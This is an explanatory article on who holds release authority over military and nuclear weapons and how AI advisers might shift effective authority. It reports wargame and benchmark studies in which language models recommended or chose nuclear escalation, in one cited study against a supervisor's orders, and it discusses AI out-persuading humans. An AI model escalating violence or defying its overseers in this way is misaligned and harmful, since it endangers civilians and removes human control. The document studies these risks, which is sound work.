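# Command-and-control structures for military AI: sole authority, councils, distributed release and automated release compared

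## What release authority is, and the four ways to place it

Military command and control is the set of rules, people and communications through which a state directs its armed forces. It includes release authority, the recognised power to order the use of a weapon. Most of the documented cases and much of the vocabulary come from nuclear weapons, but conventional forces must also decide who may order fire. That decision matters for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that armed forces are now buying to read sensor data, assess the situation and suggest a response, because a president acting alone, a committee and a commander cut off from both may respond differently to the same recommendation.

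Suppose infrared satellites indicate that missiles are rising from a hostile country and heading for the capital. Radars have not yet detected them, and if real, they will land within half an hour. Release authority is the power to order a reply. Under sole authority, one executive can give the order without anyone else's agreement. Under a council, several named officials must agree before the order is valid. Under distributed release, any of several authorised holders, such as regional commanders, can give the order within set limits. Under automated release, a machine fires when events meet conditions that people set in advance, with no further human decision.

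### From warning to launch

Doctrine separates command from control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites the Australian version, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. In nuclear documents, control has a more physical sense. The US Department of Defense instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines it as the measures that direct nuclear forces, guard against unauthorised use and keep the weapons in authorised hands. Release authority is therefore part of command, while locks, codes and guards are part of control. People easily confuse the two because either can prevent a launch.

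Seven steps lie between the satellite report and a launch: sensing, assessment, advice, authorisation, authentication, transmission and execution. In the US sequence, sensors first detect an event and analysts combine the data with intelligence, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters. Staff then confirm by voice with the sensor sites what the automated displays show. For North America, the commander of the joint US-Canadian air defence command judges whether an attack is in progress. The aim is to have two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. In the example above, only the satellites have reported, so the assessment still lacks a second source.

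The President receives the assessment over an emergency conference, and advisers brief him on what a nuclear strike could achieve and on its diplomatic and legal implications. He then decides, and may ignore their advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that he does not need the agreement of his military advisers or of Congress to give a valid order. The order goes to the forces with a code that lets crews check that it is genuine. Aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications cites an estimate that 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems support the President's sole authority.

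An AI system could enter at almost any point:

| Step | Question it settles | Where an AI system can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Has something happened? | Picking launches out of satellite and radar data |
| Assessment | Is it an attack, and on whom? | Estimating how likely the warning is to be real |
| Advice | What could we do about it? | Drawing up options, ranking them, recommending one |
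| Authorisation | Shall we use the weapon? | Nowhere, unless the state has chosen automated release |
| Authentication | Is the order genuine? | Checking messages for forgery or error |
| Transmission | Has the order reached the forces? | Routing messages around damaged links |
| Execution | Does the weapon do what the order says? | Guiding the weapon, or choosing targets within the order |

The four structures differ at authorisation. A state with a council needs satellites, codes and crews just as a state with sole authority does.

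### Why two keys do not make a council

The two-person rule, the best-known nuclear safeguard, superficially resembles shared authority. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, requires at least two cleared people who know the task whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. In US missile silos, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes, two people must turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

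A two-person rule differs from a council in what the second person judges. Under the rule, both people must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised action in the task at hand, a test that a U.S. Air Force instruction also sets. The officer at the second key checks procedure and is not asked to judge whether the war is a good idea. A council member has the right to refuse an order because it seems unwise, and the order is then void. If a silo officer refuses a lawful order, the missile may well stay where it is, but the order remains valid and other crews can carry it out.

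Code locks enforce a decision about release authority that somebody has made elsewhere. A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the right code, and US missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. But the enforcement is imperfect, and Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, notes that permissive action links have never guaranteed more than a delay, since someone with enough time might bypass them. If a government split a code among three ministers and gave each the right to withhold a part, that right would make them a council, and the lock would enforce it.

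One engineering rule in the handbook is relevant to automated release. A modern US warhead contains a switch that opens only when it receives a unique signal showing that a human intends to fire. The weapon cannot store that signal, and a person has to enter it. Designing such a warhead to fire without any human act would break the rule.

### Always and never

A conflict that insiders call the always/never dilemma underlies all these arrangements. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. For example, if only the capital holds the launch codes, a rogue crew can't launch a weapon, but a loyal crew can't launch one either after the capital is destroyed.

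*Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) describes two requirements, "always" and "never". "Always" requires that the weapons, and the links to the people who command them, survive a first attack long enough for the state to retaliate. The danger is decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who hold release authority. If it succeeds, the result is a failed release, in which a warranted order is never given or never received. "Never" requires preventing accidents, such as those caused by faulty design or careless handling, and unauthorised use, for example by an officer with his own agenda or a field commander who fires to avoid defeat.

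US design rules limit the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per credible accident. These limits apply to hardware that has not yet received the signals that enable it. They do not cover a properly coded order that the right person gives because a satellite gave wrong information. Nor would such an order count as "deliberate unauthorized use" in the US instruction of 2024, which reserves the term for acts that the President or proper command authority has not approved. Wrongful release is a wider category that includes any use the facts did not warrant, even if it was properly authorized. AI in the assessment and advice steps could make that kind of error more or less likely.

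In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter on orders given in advance, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians must control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. This can make the first two harder to reconcile. A rule that only an elected leader may authorise use keeps generals from starting a war, but it also gives the enemy a short list of people to kill.

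### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the field its usual terms for where release authority sits: assertive control, in which the political leadership keeps the authority, and delegative control, in which it passes the authority down. Narang distinguishes the two by what happens when the leadership can no longer send orders. An assertive force fails safe, because nobody can fire without central input. A delegative force fails deadly, because those who hold the weapons can still use them.

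Feaver worked out his framework by deduction. *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, his 1992–93 article, states that reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce. The framework predicted that firm civilian control over the military would go with more delegation, since civilians who trust their officers can safely hand over more authority. Arceneaux later tested the framework on India and Pakistan and found the reverse. Where the military had intervened more in politics, it had secured procedures that made the weapons quicker to use. His working paper covers only two countries, so it is stronger evidence against Feaver's explanation of delegation than for any general alternative.

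Narang objects to the two labels for a different reason. They suggest that a state picks one and stays with it, but in his view every state eventually hands over the ability to use its weapons, and states differ in whether they do so in peacetime, early in a crisis, in mid-war or only near the end. He refers to ability rather than authority because a battery commander in the field with live missiles and no locks can fire them whether or not anyone has authorized him to.

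The timing affects stability. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that enable lower-level commanders early in a crisis to use nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line. On this argument, guaranteeing that the forces are ready creates the risk, so a government could raise the danger of war without anyone deciding to fight one.

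### Whose yes, and whose no

The four structures differ in whose approval is enough to release the weapon and who can stop its release. The terms "assertive control" and "delegative control" describe how far down the chain of command authority sits. Because a sole executive and a council both keep authority at the top, these terms do not distinguish between them.

| Structure | Whose yes is enough | Whose no can stop it |
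|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | The executive's | The executive's alone |
| Council | Nobody's alone; all required members must agree | Any required member's |
| Distributed release | Any one holder's, within the set limits | No single holder's, since another may still say yes |
| Automated release | That of whoever armed the policy, given beforehand | That of anyone who can disarm it before the conditions are met; afterwards nobody's |

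If a council's rules require only two of its three members to approve an order, one refusal does not block it. Under distributed release, a superior may be able to withdraw a holder's authority, but only while the two can communicate, and the usual reason for distributing authority is the fear that they will lose contact.

The structures also differ in what happens when the leadership falls silent. If the sole executive dies and no successor takes over in time, no order comes. A council stops when it loses one indispensable member, so an enemy has more points at which to disable it. Distributed release survives the loss of any particular holder. An automated policy needs nobody to be alive, and its designers could make the leadership's silence one of the conditions for firing. Distributed and automated release therefore withstand decapitation best, but they also leave the fewest people who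 could stop a single bad judgement or a badly written condition from leading to a launch.

Distributed release often relies on predelegation, in which a leader gives subordinates release authority in advance for use under stated conditions. This is close to automated release, and Feaver and Geers observe that it implies some automaticity in retaliation. It differs from automated release because a human commander still has to judge whether the conditions hold, and can decline to act even if they do.

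Real states combine the structures. A president may hold sole authority over nuclear weapons while junior officers in the same country decide on conventional fire. Feaver and Geers quote a retired US Air Force general, Dave Deptula, who wanted engagement authority at "the lowest possible level", with the people closest to the problem. Many Western armies teach a similar approach called mission command, in which the leader states the purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to act. The mix can also vary within a nuclear force and over time. Narang writes that American submarine crews in the Cold War could have fired after losing contact with the leadership, whereas under the US handbook such crews now wait for an authorisation code from outside.

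### Formal and effective authority

Effective authority is the power to settle the outcome in practice, and the person who holds it may not be the one who formally gives the order. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US nuclear bomber force for much of the 1950s, is an example. Feaver and Geers report that in 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. President Eisenhower's instructions of that year let commanders use nuclear weapons only when events left no time for a presidential decision. LeMay's condition was looser, since he would strike on his own reading of Soviet preparations. He never did it, so the case shows only what a commander believed he could do. Still, he had the bombers, and a president who learned of the attack after take-off would have had little left to decide.

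An AI adviser is a system that assesses a situation, ranks options or recommends action to someone who holds release authority. It controls no weapons, so any effective authority it gains comes through the steps before release. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched "Agent Network", which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that fielding such systems changes who decides what and who knows what, even if no rule about authority changes. A hurried commander may never consider an option that the system leaves off the list.

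Even a system that recommends nothing has some influence. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of software that merges sensor feeds into one shared picture for commanders, which may shape the decision through what it shows. They add, fairly, that the same could be said of any information a commander reads. An AI system differs because it may be hard to check in the time available. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence is not enough to establish oversight, because opaque systems that adapt and delegate tasks to one another reduce both the operator's understanding of them and the time he has to intervene.

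## What AI advisers recommend, and how far people follow them

An AI adviser's effective authority depends on what it recommends in a crisis and whether the person with release authority follows it. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately. Some put language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, into simulated crises with no human present. Others give people a short task and machine advice, some of it wrong, and count how often they change their minds.

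### What armed forces use today

The confirmed uses are conventional. Armed forces have begun to field decision-support systems, which offer suggestions that a human expert can accept or reject, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes most of them as still in research and development. One system in service is the American Maven Smart System, which speeds up the search for targets. US Central Command has reportedly used it in the war against Iran. Little is public about the Department of War's Agent Network beyond its stated purpose.

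Outsiders know much less about nuclear command. Kahn and colleagues list it, along with maintenance and disaster relief, among the areas where militaries are developing or fielding algorithms, but the list doesn't separate working systems from projects. Public sources don't establish whether any state uses a language model in its nuclear warning or command system today.

Seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). These statements cover authorisation and leave the earlier steps, from sensing to advice, open to AI.

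### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The earliest tests used models that developers have since replaced. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let language models run invented countries while another model described the consequences. According to the position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at the start, and most produced rare outbursts of violent or nuclear action. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

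In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, a model led each of two invented nuclear powers, in effect as its sole authority. The powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

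On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent in writing, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attack to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, but the program gave each a hidden value between −95 and 1,000, with limited nuclear use at 450. To simulate accidents, Payne had the program replace the chosen action with one up to three steps higher in 5 to 15% of cases at the nuclear levels. The program notified only the side that had made the move.

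In 95% of the games, at least one side passed the threshold Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threats against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the accident rule raised to all-out war. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model picked one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened in about 7% of moves.

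The share of games in which a nuclear weapon went off may be somewhat lower than 95%. Payne's ladder ranks two kinds of threat against cities above limited nuclear strikes, so a game in which a model jumped straight to such a threat would seem to count toward the 95% even if no nuclear weapon was used. Payne mentions three strategic threats of this kind, made before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

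The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A threat against cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one first. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect who won.

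Deadlines changed the results more than anything else. Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had one of 12 to 20 turns. Excluding games in which a model played itself, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) with one.

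In one of those games, defeat meant the end of GPT-5.2's government. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, repeatedly doing less than it had announced. Gemini forecast that it would mobilise conventional forces on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into all-out war.

It is hard to say how much of this the deadline itself caused, because the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios. One prompt included a warning that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Another included the line "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that his design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and a dozen games per condition is not many. Still, a leader facing a missile warning always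 has a deadline, and someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the slow scenarios would have judged it restrained.

### A benchmark of policy questions

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, asked AI models for policy advice and did not score the answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. Varying the acting state and the wording brought the total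 to about 380,000 answers.

No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 1.9% of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, making up between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both "no escalation" (58% of its answers) and nuclear use more often than any other model.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 that share was 42%, and most of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. A president who asked once would see only one answer and couldn't tell whether another run would have given a different one. Some of the variation comes from a setting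 that adds randomness to a model's choice of words. An operator could turn it down to get the same answer every time, but that answer would be no better founded.

In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. It made no statistically significant difference for the other five models.

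A fixed list of options can also force a model to give an answer it would not otherwise give. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose that option in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly proposing mixtures such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Human experts have not answered the same questions, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 8% or 22% is high.

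### Asking in another language

All of Jensen's and Payne's prompts were in English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the prompt's language matters, using nine models and a much simpler dilemma. Two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource in a board game, and the model advises Alpha on the last move. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, which are already armed. Launching them wins immediately, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt states that the leadership expects to win and does not mention civilians or morality. Alpha is losing badly in one version and level with Beta in another. In a third, it holds 55% of the resource against Beta's 10% and would win without launching.

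GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs of every version, regardless of language. The three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did not launch in English, and launched even less often in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Alpha could win no other way, language made little difference to Sonnet, which launched in 97% of English runs and 90% of Japanese ones, but the larger Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90% in English to 43% in Japanese. Each percentage is based on 30 runs.

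Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Sonnet in the version where Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language therefore affected the launch rate more than the prompt language did. However, the 93% baseline is odd, because adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40%, and a commander would not expect that instruction to change the advice.

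He attributes this to the associations Japanese text carries with the human cost of nuclear war. Sonnet's written reasoning in the main English runs of the same version fits that explanation. Of its 30 answers, 13 contained moral vocabulary, and only one of those 13 ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. However, a model produces its reasons and its choice together, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which could have influenced the wording of the Japanese versions, although the effect also appeared in a Google model.

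Most of the models still launched in Japanese, so using Japanese is not a general safeguard. French is perhaps the more practical case, because France has nuclear weapons. When Alpha was already winning, Sonnet's launch rate was 40% in English and 0% in French, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 53% in English and 100% in French. The French would have learned very little about either model from a safety test in English.

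### Why the rates differ so much

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2% of the benchmark's answers. Part of this gap arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. An average game lasted nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, slightly above the highest rate in the benchmark, and each decision were independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%, and higher in longer games.

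Differences in counting can't explain the whole gap. In Payne's games, at least 268 of roughly 650 moves, about two in five, involved nuclear weapons, the mildest being an announcement that they were under consideration. In the benchmark, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23% of answers. The categories don't match exactly, but the models in the games clearly chose nuclear options more often.

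GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so it offers a rough control:

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Leader of a nuclear power | Adviser to a real nuclear-armed state | Adviser to the only nuclear power |
| Decisions | Up to 40 turns against another model | One question | The last move of a fixed game |
| Options | 30 | 5 | 11 |
| What a strike brings | Territory, at a cost in forces | No score | Certain victory, no retaliation |
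| GPT-5.2 | Passed the mark for nuclear use in 64% of games | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The columns cover nearly the same model but very different tasks. GPT-5.2 launches almost every time when a strike wins and carries no penalty. One of its written rationales for Touchent's game mentions the lack of a penalty for launching. It almost never chooses to use a nuclear weapon when that is one of five plain options in an unscored question. The leader in Payne's game falls between these two results, in a setting where it can gain from escalating and its opponent may escalate first.

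The rate of nuclear use depends on the model, its role, its options and how success is defined. The benchmark is closer to an adviser's job, because the model recommends and someone else decides, while Payne's game is closer to a crisis, with an opponent, a history and a time limit. To learn how its own adviser would behave, an armed force would have to test that system with its actual instructions and documents, under the time limits of the real job. The published rates also apply to particular model versions, and developers have since released newer ones. No person received the advice in any of these experiments.

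### What people do with the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when evidence suggests the machine is more reliable.

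Aversion to a system's advice can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues have the most direct evidence on military personnel. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public. These 702 were the respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university in an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Both groups saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst,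 and were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. They could keep their answer or switch.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
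| Did not switch to follow correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the label made practically no difference to the young members of the public. It hardly mattered to the cadets whether the advice came from a machine or a human.

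The reason is less certain. Kahn and colleagues point to military training and courses on AI, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't fully explain it. Timing may also matter, because the public answered in 2022, before chatbots were common, and the cadets answered three years later.

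The third row of the table probably overstates aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 524 rounds with such advice; the published count is 516. Kahn and colleagues say they included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the total is about what one would get without that filter. If the filter was not applied, a cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the advice counts as having rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. Their finding that aversion is far more common than automation bias is therefore weaker than the finding on wrong advice.

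In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, published in 2024, over-reliance on AI resembled the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are more confident than they should be, rather than simply falling as people learned more about AI. Older research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a warning system's sensors have been right for ten years, its operators may therefore fail to check them when they are wrong.

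Senior officers are much closer than cadets to advising a president, but researchers have mainly asked them about their trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. A related survey at the same colleges, reported in Brookings' *Trust but verify*, was motivated by the concern that officers who distrust a system will take longer to approve targets. Officers' answers about hypothetical systems are weak evidence of how they would respond to a real recommendation with ten minutes to decide.

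### Advice that argues back

The adviser in the aircraft task gave only an answer, but a language model can also argue for its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well such systems persuade, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

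The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from putting more information into the conversation, and doing it faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, coached experts performed as well as it did.

These were written conversations in which the AI systems were instructed to persuade, not briefings to a leader about a possible attack. An AI military adviser might not be given that instruction. But a human aide who disagreed with it at a crisis conference would face the same disadvantage, because the aide could not produce ten supporting points in a few seconds. The result suggests a simple precaution of limiting how much a system may write and how fast. Nobody has tested whether that works on someone about to decide on a launch.

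### The missing experiment

None of this work varies the release structure, and a search found no experiment that changes who must agree before a weapon is released while keeping the warning and the AI advice the same. Kahn and colleagues tested individuals and suggest team experiments for later. Jensen and colleagues leave open whether a model's tendencies change what human decision-makers do. A survey experiment on automated nuclear threats, cited by Payne, concerns a release structure, but it measures how credible the threats seem, not how people handle advice.

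The nearest relative comes from outside the military. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining people with a machine. In one, a person makes a judgement, sees the machine's advice and decides. In the other, the person and the machine judge separately, and a second person settles the matter if they disagree. Let $h$ be the chance that a person is right and $m$ the chance that the machine is right. Let $t$ be the chance that a mistaken person accepts correct advice, and $f$ the chance that a person who was right gives in to wrong advice. The chance of a correct decision with an adviser is

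$$hm + h(1-m)(1-f) + (1-h)m\,t$$

and with a second person to break ties it is

$$hm + h(1-m)h + (1-h)m\,h.$$

The tie-breaker formula differs only in that $h$, the second person's accuracy, replaces both $1-f$ and $t$. An adviser therefore gives better results only if the person can tell right advice from wrong well enough to make up for the lack of a second opinion. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, mistaken people accept correct advice half the time ($t = 0.5$), and people who were right give in to wrong advice a fifth of the time ($f = 0.2$). The adviser arrangement then gives the correct decision in 79% of cases and the tie-breaker in 83%.

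The model assumes that the two people and the machine err independently, which weakens this result as an argument for requiring a second person's agreement. In a missile warning, all three might be relying on the same satellite. The formulas also treat every error as equally bad, although a wrongful release and a failed release differ in severity. And unlike a council member, a tie-breaker votes only when the others disagree and cannot block a decision on which they agree.

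*Choose Your Agent* (2026) varies the machine's role instead. In its negotiation game, an AI system could recommend a move, coach the player, or act as a delegate whose decision the player could not veto. The system took about 10.5 seconds to respond, or 18% of the time for each decision. When it advised or coached rather than making the move itself, this delay left the player less time to think.

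A sole executive may have only a few minutes to decide whether to follow a persuasive recommendation from an AI adviser. No experiment has yet shown whether adding a second person with the right to refuse would catch a wrong recommendation or just use up the remaining time.

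## Sole authority: one executive decides

In the United States, neither Congress nor the armed forces can veto a lawful nuclear order from the president, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Even John F. Kennedy was unsure whether he could act alone. In 1962 he asked his military advisers in writing whether he could start a nuclear attack without first consulting the defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. They told him he could, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*

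### How a restraint became sole authority

Sole authority began as a way to stop nuclear attacks. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history for the Federation of American Scientists, uses declassified documents to show how little President Truman had to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved a directive to drop the first bomb on one of four cities when the weather allowed, and further bombs as they became ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

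The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would soon be ready. The military planned to use it on 19 August, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025). Marshall wrote on Groves's memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

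Marshall's note required the president's approval but did not settle whether that approval would be enough if everyone else objected. The National Security Council settled this in September 1948 by adopting the conclusions of the paper NSC-30, under which the president decides on atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". Truman still saw the power mainly as a restraint. During the Berlin blockade that summer, he had told his defense secretary that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. The bombs had no locks then, so he kept them in civilian custody.

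The justification for sole authority changed as the Soviet Union built its own nuclear forces. Truman had wanted it to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but by Knight-Boyle's account, the main argument for it today is that it allows the United States to use them quickly. Truman and Eisenhower refused to let Britain limit the president's freedom to act, and a 1958 agreement promised only "every possible step" to consult before use. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance authority for emergencies, which later presidents withdrew.

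The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) reaffirms that the president is "the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". According to *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024), the report is the public summary of classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued in April 2024.

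### From warning to launch order

In Senate testimony in 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished launch decisions in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. The United States designed its procedure for the first kind.

Much of the work behind a US president's decision to use nuclear weapons happens years earlier. The president issues guidance on what the weapons should achieve, and the Pentagon turns it into instructions for planners, who choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase nicknamed the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, so officials simplified it, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a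 restaurant menu.

Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service between them give these approximate times for an attack by land-based missiles from Russia:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At launch | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once |
| Within minutes | Warning teams report how confident they are, and staff may bring in the president |
| About 10 minutes after launch | Ground radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight, depending on where they came from |
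| Once the president knows | He has less than 10 minutes to decide, by analysts' estimates |
| About 1 minute after his order | The Pentagon's command centre has sent a coded message to the forces |
| From 2 minutes after crews receive it | Land-based missiles can leave their silos; submarines need about 15 minutes |
| About 30 minutes after launch | The Russian missiles land |

Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time.

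The warning conference normally adds more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president immediately. When he wants to discuss nuclear strikes, they open a formal decision conference. He can choose a strike from the book, do nothing or ask for a new option. Planners can plan a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one would take too long, partly because lawyers and other staff have to review it.

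To give the order, the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The message to the crews contains the codes that unlock the weapons. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them, even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

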